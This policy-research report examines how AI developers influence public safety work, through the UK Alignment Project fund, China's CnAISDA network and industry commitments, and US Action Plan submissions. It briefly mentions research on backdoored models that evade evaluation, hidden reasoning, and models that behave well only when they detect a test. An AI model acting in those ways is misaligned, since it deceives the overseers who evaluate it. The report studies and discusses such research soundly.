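The joint projects that the institute or its partners have announced cover capabilities, safeguards, monitoring, poisoned data and effects on users and jobs. None is about structural constraints such as licensing, limits on computing power or ways to verify a halt to training.

Ministers had not ruled out binding rules when the Anthropic memorandum appeared. A statement from early 2025 on the UK Parliament website repeated the government's promise of "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention these requirements or ask the companies to help design them. The companies would have had little reason to volunteer, and the government also had reason to leave the requirements out because it was asking the same companies to invest.

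Some of the joint findings could nevertheless support limits. Souly and colleagues note that normal evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves well until someone uses the trigger. Testing a finished model may therefore not be enough, and a government might require every developer to control where its training data comes from. The paper recommends research on filtering data and detecting backdoors, but doesn't propose such a rule.

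Chain-of-thought research could lead in a similar direction. Shah and Farquhar describe a measure of how much reasoning a model's design allows it to do without writing anything readable. A regulator could use such a measure to forbid designs that allow too much hidden reasoning, regardless of how a particular model scored on tests. The institute's current plans are milder. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them.

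## The Alignment Project, a public fund that developers help pay for

The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The backers do none of the funded research, whereas Anthropic's staff ran experiments in the poisoning study. They could influence the work mainly by affecting which topics qualify and which applicants receive funding.

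### Who pays

Ministers launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named nine partners, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Six more, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in February 2026, and the total passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Including the institute, the fund has 16 backers. Few of them have said publicly how much they gave.

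| Backer | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Up to $1 million, for Canadian research only |
| Anthropic | No published value |
| Microsoft | No published value |

OpenAI's grant is about 21 per cent of the fund's £27 million, and 47 per cent of the £12 million it gained in February. The frontier developers' combined share must be higher, but it can't be calculated without the missing figures for Anthropic and Microsoft. At least part of Anthropic's support was computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

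Amazon is not one of the six frontier developers, and it is unclear from the announcements whether its credits count towards the fund's total. OpenAI and Amazon together supplied up to 39 per cent of the fund if the credits are included, or up to a third of a larger sum if they were additional.

The trade publication DIGIT called £27 million a "rounding error" beside spending on AI development and questioned how seriously the backers took the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its grant was less than 0.001% of that. But alignment research outside companies is a small field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. So a developer can become an important funder of the field at very little cost to itself.

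### Who wrote the research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute wrote the fund's research agenda, *Our priority research areas*. The agenda limits the fund to ways of reducing the risks from misaligned AI systems and sets two challenges. The first is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is to design systems that do not attempt them. Under these challenges, the agenda lists questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

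The research agenda covers some topics in much more detail than others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), and in particular debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The institute attributed the imbalance to the past work of its own staff and collaborators. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist at the time, had proposed debate in 2018 while at OpenAI, with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The agenda also refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

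The people who held the idea of debate probably brought it to the public agenda. As with the research on self-copying, there is no evidence that a company asked for it. OpenAI and Microsoft became backers five months after applications closed, too late to shape the first call as funders. Anthropic was a backer from the launch, but the published documents do not show whether it saw a draft. The institute said in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately concentrated on areas "the AI safety community currently underrates".

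A board of seven advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Two of them have ties to frontier developers. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out. The government's two announcements and the fund's website list only his university post. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which does not back the fund. The other five are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

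Kolter had been an adviser to the fund for almost seven months before OpenAI gave any money, so OpenAI's grant did not buy his seat. But from February 2026 he was helping to guide a public fund while also helping to govern one of its largest known donors. The fund's website should at least mention this overlap.

### How applicants win a grant

Applicants first submitted a short outline, including up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. The institute's "research sponsors" judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. An application had to pass on all five, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

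The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 reached the next stage, so the sponsors had rejected about seven in eight. Each remaining applicant had three or four weeks to improve the proposal with a sponsor's help. A separate panel then assessed the full applications. It excluded the sponsors so that they could not favour proposals they had worked on. A selection board made the final decisions, choosing 60 projects in eight countries for funding.

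*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says that in the last stage each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". It does not specify how much weight these scores carry or whether funders must publish their criteria. A developer could therefore have given low scores to proposals it disliked, though only among those the institute's staff had already shortlisted. No published record shows whether Anthropic scored any proposals.

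OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund could afford. The dates support this, because full applications were due on 15 October 2025 and the institute had planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit backer of the fund, helps administer the grant, which puts another organisation between OpenAI and the researchers.

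The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for roughly 12 projects. In its statement, OpenAI does not identify the projects or explain who matched them to the money. OpenAI had no say in who received the money if the fund gave it to the next 12 on the panel's list, but a considerable say if it picked 12 from a longer list of good proposals, even if the selection process did not change.

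Other backers did direct their contributions. The Canadian institute's money was for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*), and it paid for four projects by Canadian researchers. A German institute, by contrast, reported that its grant came from the British science department. The Alignment Project is thus partly a pooled fund and partly a shared application process through which separate funders pay for separate projects. How closely a developer is connected to a grantee depends on which arrangement covers the developer's money.

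### What the grants pay for

The table sorts six of the 60 projects by their main product. Measurement projects produce evidence of how a model behaves or how often it fails. Method or theory projects produce ways to design, train or supervise models, or accounts of how to do so. A third group, limits on development, would cover research on structural constraints.

| Project | Researchers | Group |
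|---|---|---|
| "Scientist AI", a system designed to be safe from the start | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio | Method or theory |
| Incentives, information and memory in AI systems | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Method or theory |
| A more predictable training algorithm | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Method or theory |
| Correcting misaligned behaviour through continued training | Linglong Kong (Amii, Canada) | Method or theory |
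| Estimating rare failures in language models | Bei Jiang (Amii, Canada) | Measurement |
| Models that can tell when someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany) | Measurement |

Four of the six projects aim to develop methods or theory, two measure models and none studies limits on development. Six projects are too few to show the balance among all 60, especially as the institute chose three of them to illustrate the fund's range. The fund's scope is a better guide to the rest. The fund asks for ways to reduce risk, so applicants who proposed only to measure a model would have to show how the measurement would help do that.

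Some of this work is far removed from testing finished models. The Stanford project, for example, studies training, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step. With the usual algorithms, researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed an algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a meaningful scale to find out whether it can steer training towards safer solutions.

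Both measurement projects address weaknesses in ordinary evaluation. Jiang is borrowing statistical tools from other fields that study rare events, because a failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of a thousand. Amii (2026) reports grants of $165,000 each to Jiang and Kong for one year, with an option to extend. The German team is studying models that behave well only when they detect a test. It has funding for five full-time researchers over two years and will publish benchmarks and techniques for reducing this behavior, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

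The project by Bergemann and Morris is the most relevant to policy. It applies the economics of rules and incentives to AI, and is meant to help design institutions around systems already in use. That could inform regulation, but it does not address whether a company should build a system.

Research funded by the Alignment Project has begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the project and from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It examines a technique for instilling good behaviour partway through a model's training. It cites research that OpenAI published that March on the same technique, so a public grant paid outsiders to examine a method that a developer was already studying. The acknowledgement does not identify which of the fund's backers paid.

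### Whether pooling limits the developers' influence

The LawZero grant is good evidence that developers do not control the awards, because LawZero's system, if it worked, would be an alternative to the backers' own products. Developers are competing to build agents that act on their own, while LawZero is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The grant also raises a different conflict of interest, since Bengio founded LawZero and advises the fund. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it did not explain how it handled this one when it announced the award.

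OpenAI said it wants such work because today's leading methods may fail on more powerful systems, in which case the field will need ideas from outside the companies. The argument is sensible, and it also suits OpenAI, which proposes that developers concentrate on research requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing power while outsiders pursue theory and unconventional ideas. The fund's support follows a similar division. It offers money, computing credits, expert advice and investment, but its published terms do not promise access to unreleased models. A grantee with a better method would still need a developer's consent to try it on the company's next system. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued at the launch that "heavy reliance on corporate partners" raised questions about independence while private companies still controlled the most powerful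 systems.

Backers may also benefit from the results. Grantees own what they invent but must give the fund a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, potentially including developers. Restrictions on publication depend on the project and who funds it, and the institute told applicants to check with their funder.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, runs a separate AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, following calls for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. These subjects are closer to current products and their misuse than the Alignment Project's questions about learning theory or economics. With only two funds to compare, the difference may come from their purposes, but it suggests that developers' money does not by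 itself determine what research a fund supports. The organisation that writes the call for proposals probably matters more.

The Alignment Project's call also leaves out limits on development. Both of its challenges are about making powerful systems safe, on the assumption that someone will build them. Governance and policy studies can qualify if they fit the agenda, but a proposal to verify a cap on computing power or a halt to training would have had trouble passing the relevance test. Even a sympathetic funder might not have been able to support it, because the rules let funders add criteria but do not mention waiving any.

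Developers had an obvious interest in this omission, but none of the fund's other backers prevented it. The 16 backers include three governments' safety institutes, two British research funders and several philanthropies, any of which could have paid for such research separately. The institute published the number of unsuccessful applications but not their subjects, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rejected studies of limits or never received any.

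A second round could have provided better evidence, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been backers before the institute wrote the call, and outsiders could have compared the new agenda with the old one. In February 2026 the government said the round would open that summer. By August, the home page of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

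## Companies in China's AI safety and development institutions

Published accounts of CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to the safety institutes, name no company as a funder or member, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publicly back the Alignment Project. Chinese developers take part in public safety work mainly through an industry alliance and the committees that write national standards, and state bodies lead both. The Chinese government can also order developers to assess a model before the public uses it. Chinese developers therefore have less bargaining power than developers that voluntarily let the British or American institute test their models.

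### A network of eight institutions

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and found that CnAISDA had no separate staff, research teams or budget. Its website existed only in English. The word "network" in its Chinese name describes it better than "association" in its English name. DigiChina listed the eight members shortly before CnAISDA's launch alongside an AI summit in Paris.

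| Member | Type | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact point; employs several of the network's experts |
| Peking University | University | Its researchers found a flaw that made a DeepSeek model reason without stopping |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Research on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-supported laboratory | Trains its own models and runs a large evaluation platform |
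| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre | Brings researchers together; has tested models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Co-hosted the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models, helps write standards and runs the industry alliance's secretariat |
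| China Center for Information Industry Development | Research centre under the industry ministry | Coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association |

This structure spared the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become China's safety institute. Some had already put up websites to claim the role.

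For some months it was unclear which part of the government supported the network. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who speaks for CnAISDA in public, wrote only that it had government support. Singer and colleagues suspected the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Later in 2025 they reported, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that an official from the commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing.

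CnAISDA's founding document makes six proposals, all about international cooperation. It proposes that the United Nations be the main forum for AI governance and that safety institutes share what they learn. It also calls for joint action against misuse, help for developing countries, and scientific agreement on "red lines", with early warnings for systems that could threaten human existence. It describes companies as partners that should share information on safety standards, regulations and technology, but does not give them a seat in the network or task the network with testing their models.

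Although no company is known to have joined the eight founding institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory itself develops AI models. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo described it as a frontier model developer, a state-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a possible evaluator of other companies' models. The British and American institutes train no competing products, but the Shanghai laboratory would be examining a competitor if it tested a model from Alibaba.

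### The AI Industry Alliance

Companies take part through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The alliance's secretary-general is also the president of CAICT, which belongs to CnAISDA. Companies in the alliance therefore deal regularly with a CnAISDA member without belonging to CnAISDA themselves.

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance's cloud business, and two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot, which later made Kimi K3, was not among the first signatories.

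In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation. At that session, representatives of CAICT and other members released an expanded version of the commitments, called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Its opening names the "members" of CnAISDA as its authors. These members are the research institutions, not the companies that sign the framework. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the second round, but did not give a reason.

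In February 2026, thirteen companies signed another set of alliance commitments, on the safety of AI agents (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Developers also attend events with CnAISDA's members. Triolo saw both groups together in workshops and policy discussions at the 2026 conference in Shanghai. Attending gives a company the chance to argue for its views, but it creates no obligations and does not show that the company agrees with the organisers.

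### What the commitments took from Seoul

The alliance's text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others had signed seven months earlier at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found similar promises and some identical wording. He concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably directly inspired the Chinese version.

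| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Alliance, December 2024 | CnAISDA framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack models to find severe threats | Attack models before each release or update; give priority to fields such as education, health care and finance | Unchanged |
| Limits on risk | Set red lines for severe risks, and steps to take if a model reaches them | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Unchanged |
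| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate" safety measures | Unchanged |
| Frontier research | Study the risks of large models | Assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in areas such as agents and robots | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings |

The alliance adopted the promise to test but dropped the red lines. A company might, for example, set its red line at a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. It would then have to decide in advance what to do if a model reached that point, and outsiders could check whether it acted as planned. A "realistic baseline" could be as modest as a maximum rate of harmful answers. A red line comes closer to a limit than a baseline does, though neither is a structural constraint, because both depend on how a particular model performs.

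Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it would not overregulate AI. Companies also had reasons to prefer looser wording. The published texts do not show whether the companies, CAICT or the ministry left out the red lines, so industry influence and government policy could explain the omission equally well.

The alliance also added commitments suited to Chinese conditions. Two of its six commitments cover data and infrastructure security, including measures to detect data poisoning, encrypt business data and test systems for weaknesses. The commitments also address open-source models, which matters because several signatories, including DeepSeek, release models that anyone can download.

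AI Frontiers described the 2025 framework as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. The seventh commitment covers cooperation, along with training to improve people's AI skills. The change to the sixth commitment is less encouraging, because the new English text added misuse in high-risk settings but removed bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Although the framework's heading suggests more attention to frontier risk than its predecessor, companies are no longer asked to study whether their agents might escape control.

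### Testing and disclosure since the signatures

CAICT runs its own tests, and the alliance helps it recruit companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies could register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results.

The published results usually do not show how individual companies performed. In July 2025 CAICT reported on coding security tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", but ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of the results. Anonymity may make companies more willing to register, but the results then give customers little help in choosing a model.

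Some developers help with the testing. The state body CAICT and Ant Group, one of the 17 signatories, jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6 per cent of its reasoning processes. They treated the result as a new kind of content risk, a category that here includes material the Chinese government considers politically sensitive.

In February 2026 CAICT greatly expanded its benchmark. According to Concordia AI, the second version covers deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and model self-awareness. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun another state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

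Companies have published little about their own tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. The firm could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine of those models had results at or before launch. Seven of the nine developers had signed the alliance's commitments, either themselves or through a subsidiary.

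These figures do not prove that the signatories broke their commitments. Many of the releases may predate the commitments, and companies may have tested models privately. In the alliance's text, they agreed to disclose a model's abilities, limits and potential risks, but not test results. The evidence on the Seoul commitments is more direct. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, although it also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

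### Companies and technical standards

Standards give companies a better chance to affect what the government tests. TC260, a national technical committee, is the main standards body for AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it China's most influential AI standards body and described its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand AI risks.

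On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state body that evaluates information security. None of them comes from a company, although Zhou's laboratory trains models. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, AI guardrails, data security and services that imitate human companions.

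Companies help draft standards that regulators could use. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the 17 companies that had signed a promise to regulate themselves had also given input to a set of standards that took effect on 1 November 2025.

One body involved in drafting the standard also helped to write sample test questions, which it marketed as a supplement to the standard. Some of these questions check whether a model recognises advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Companies probably had little say over these political limits. They know more than officials about how to run a test at scale, and could have argued about how many questions to ask or what error rate to allow. The China Media Project's article does not identify the changes that each company requested.

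An older case is stronger evidence that the alliance can affect policy. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups made recommendations and wrote an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer says these recommendations laid the foundation for later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The timing supports a claim of influence, but CAICT officials led the groups, so the ministry may have used the alliance to try out ideas its own experts already favoured, while companies warned of practical problems.

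### Influence when the government can compel testing

China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Singer and colleagues explained that companies offering it to the public must evaluate its security, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Companies must also register public models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that refuses a required assessment risks losing its home market, so it cannot bargain by threatening to withdraw.

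Companies therefore have more reason to influence the rules before they take effect. The draft of the 2023 regulation was stricter than the final version, which gave development and safety equal weight. More recently, the government strengthened the protection of children in its rules on AI companions but removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Concordia AI had expected these changes, according to its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

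Both cases resemble a successful industry appeal, but neither account identifies a company's request that officials accepted. Singer and colleagues attributed the 2023 change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns. A government that wants growth will often choose the policy companies prefer without their asking. Independent experts also contributed to the change. ChinAI pointed to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, about how experts shaped amendments to the regulation.

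Chinese companies also face few legal requirements on frontier risks. According to Zhang, Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. Chinese evaluators therefore need companies' cooperation on dangers such as loss of control almost as much as British evaluators do.

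Open models reduce this dependence. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can test it, remove its safeguards and publish the results without asking permission. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an analysis of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, for this work. But such tests can come too late, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

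The government is also extending its control over releases. In October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of restricted exports, and companies would have to register before exporting any of them. Models trained on what the government classes as "core data" could not be exported. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that both companies had already completed registration. The core-data ban would be a structural constraint because it would apply however well a model scored on a safety test, although its purpose would be to protect data.

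Liability rules may give companies another reason to help draft TC260 standards. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). Official commentary on the opinion adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company facing a lawsuit might point to its compliance with a TC260 standard as evidence of care.

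Close ties between companies and the state make capture harder to recognise. Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo's co-author, reported that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned, and that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority of their own. Regulators were concerned mainly with information control. If companies study what regulators require, public and private research may overlap because the government influences the companies.

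Companies do not always know what the government intends. In July 2026, the heads of several laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing open models. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced models. Graylin thought the laboratories might not have been told, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the planned controls might have been narrower than a general ban. The October proposal supports the last explanation, because it would leave most AI technology free to export.

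### Safety effort, diplomatic body or victim of the growth agenda

The best argument that CnAISDA is a serious safety effort is who is involved in it. Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues judged that the network had raised the standing of experts who seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, listed CnAISDA as an example in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It quoted the network's own statement about the importance of AI governance, which is weaker evidence than a test or a rule would be.

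CnAISDA's activities better fit the view that it exists to represent China abroad. An international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. Its initial members were nine countries and the European Union. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. A few months later, CnAISDA offered on its website to represent China in talks with such institutes. AI Frontiers called it more of "an engagement platform than a supervision system". This role also suits developers because it places no new demands on them at home.

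CnAISDA may matter less even as China's representative abroad. China and the United States began an official AI dialogue in May 2026, and 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization that July. The Chinese government now has other ways to discuss AI with foreign governments, some of which carry more authority than a network of research institutions.

The priority given to economic growth explains much of what CnAISDA has not done. Singer and colleagues thought Chinese leaders supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that the leaders' immediate aim was to promote AI. Even its name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Yao and other experts can still be sincere under this explanation, since they can gain a platform without the power to slow a company down.

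Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference in July 2026 but formed different impressions. Triolo saw a maturing system in which Shanghai built the tools for testing models and Beijing's institutes worked out which risks to test for. Graylin heard that loss of control was still largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, and that American limits on chip exports left them fewer resources for safety tests. The companies had an interest in making the argument about chip exports. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Triolo was describing research institutions while Graylin was describing developers and regulators.

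President Xi Jinping's speech at that conference gave the safety experts some help. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that it contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, expected more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what companies could release. Xiaomeng Lu of the risk consultancy Eurasia Group noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

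By early September, China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and TC260 issued a third version of its safety framework later that month. Also that autumn, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and GLM-5.3's developer released the model in stages. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered all of these developments in its headlines, but did not credit CnAISDA in any of them.

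## Developers' submissions to national research plans

In the United States, developers' written requests to the government are often public, so outsiders can compare them with what officials later wrote. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent the White House detailed proposals for its AI Action Plan, which appeared that July. Accounts of Chinese AI rules rarely identify which company asked for which change.

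### How outside views reach a research plan

Officials often begin a national research plan with a request for information, a published set of questions that anyone may answer. They may later publish a draft and invite comments on it. US agencies usually post the answers and comments after removing personal details and trade secrets.

Officials also hold expert meetings and receive private briefings from developers' staff. Meeting organisers may publish a report and a list of participants, but they seldom record who proposed each idea. The NIST consortium's task groups have the same gap in their records. The only record of a private briefing may be a diary entry or a line in a lobbying disclosure. The published letters are therefore only part, and possibly the less important part, of what developers tell officials.

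In April 2025 NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal research over three to five years. NITRD (2025) announced that officials would also consider the responses already submitted for the Action Plan, so they would consider a letter a company sent in March for both plans.

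*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with each government's outreach and consultation design. In Australia, individuals sent 36 per cent of the responses and firms sent 24 per cent.

### What three developers asked for

The White House took responses to the Action Plan request from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and NITRD published 10,068 of them.

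OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would keep the government informed about their models and get relief from state AI laws in return. The Commerce Department would run it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and give companies a single "front door" to the government. Federal agencies would test models on secure premises and check foreign models for back doors. OpenAI also suggested requiring AI companies, presumably including itself, to supply computing power to public universities.

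Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on its agreements with developers. It wanted NIST to design national security tests with the companies, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, and it wanted government testers to have classified computing. It also accepted that developers should be required to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It did not ask for grants for safety research.

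Google (2025) wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, but did not mention the institute. It proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, under which other countries would accept an American test instead of running their own. Google made the most requests about research funding, including faster grants for early-stage work and better access for scientists to computing power, data and advanced models. It also argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models.

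Anthropic and OpenAI did support one structural constraint, limits on computing power for Chinese competitors, but proposed no equivalent for American developers. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had made for sale to China. OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on China, while Google worried that existing rules placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

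### What the July plan adopted, changed and ignored

The table compares developers' requests on testing, the institute and research funding with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also covers state laws and liability, because OpenAI proposed relief from them as a reward for taking part in testing. "Ignored" means that the plan contains no matching proposal, whatever officials thought of the request.

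| Request | Who asked | July 2025 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the institute in the Commerce Department | Anthropic; OpenAI suggested redesigning it | The institute stays there and leads federal testing | Adopted |
| Test frontier models for national security risks with developers | All three | The institute leads this work with developers | Adopted |
| Check foreign models for back doors and malign influence | OpenAI | The institute leads this work with national security agencies | Adopted |
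| Recruit experts to test models | Anthropic | Recruit leading AI researchers to the institute and other agencies | Adopted |
| Give government testers classified computing | Anthropic | High-security data centres for military and intelligence use | Changed |
| Help build a private testing industry | Google | Public testbeds, and meetings for agencies and researchers | Changed |
| Require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | None | Ignored |
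| Get other countries to accept "home government" tests | Google | None | Ignored |
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI and Google | Consider states' AI rules when awarding federal funds | Changed |
| Protect companies that join the partnership from liability | OpenAI | None | Ignored |
| Fund basic AI research | Google | Make it a priority, with no sum attached | Adopted |
| Improve researchers' access to computing power | Google | Expand a national programme that shares computing, models and data | Adopted |
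| Require companies to give universities computing power | OpenAI | Voluntary partnerships with technology companies | Changed |

Of the 13 requests, the plan adopted six, changed four and left out three. On the two requests that would have placed a new duty on developers, the administration was less willing to bind developers than Anthropic and OpenAI were. The plan dropped Anthropic's conditional testing requirement and turned OpenAI's levy of computing power into a voluntary partnership.

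The request to override state laws made more progress later. A December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them.

### Whether the letters caused the matches

Some of the adopted requests were for things that already existed. The institute already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the plan could have continued the testing without a developer's letter. Anthropic's request to preserve the institute mattered more, because the institute might not have survived the change of administration. But the Commerce Department had already kept it under a new name in June, a month before the plan appeared.

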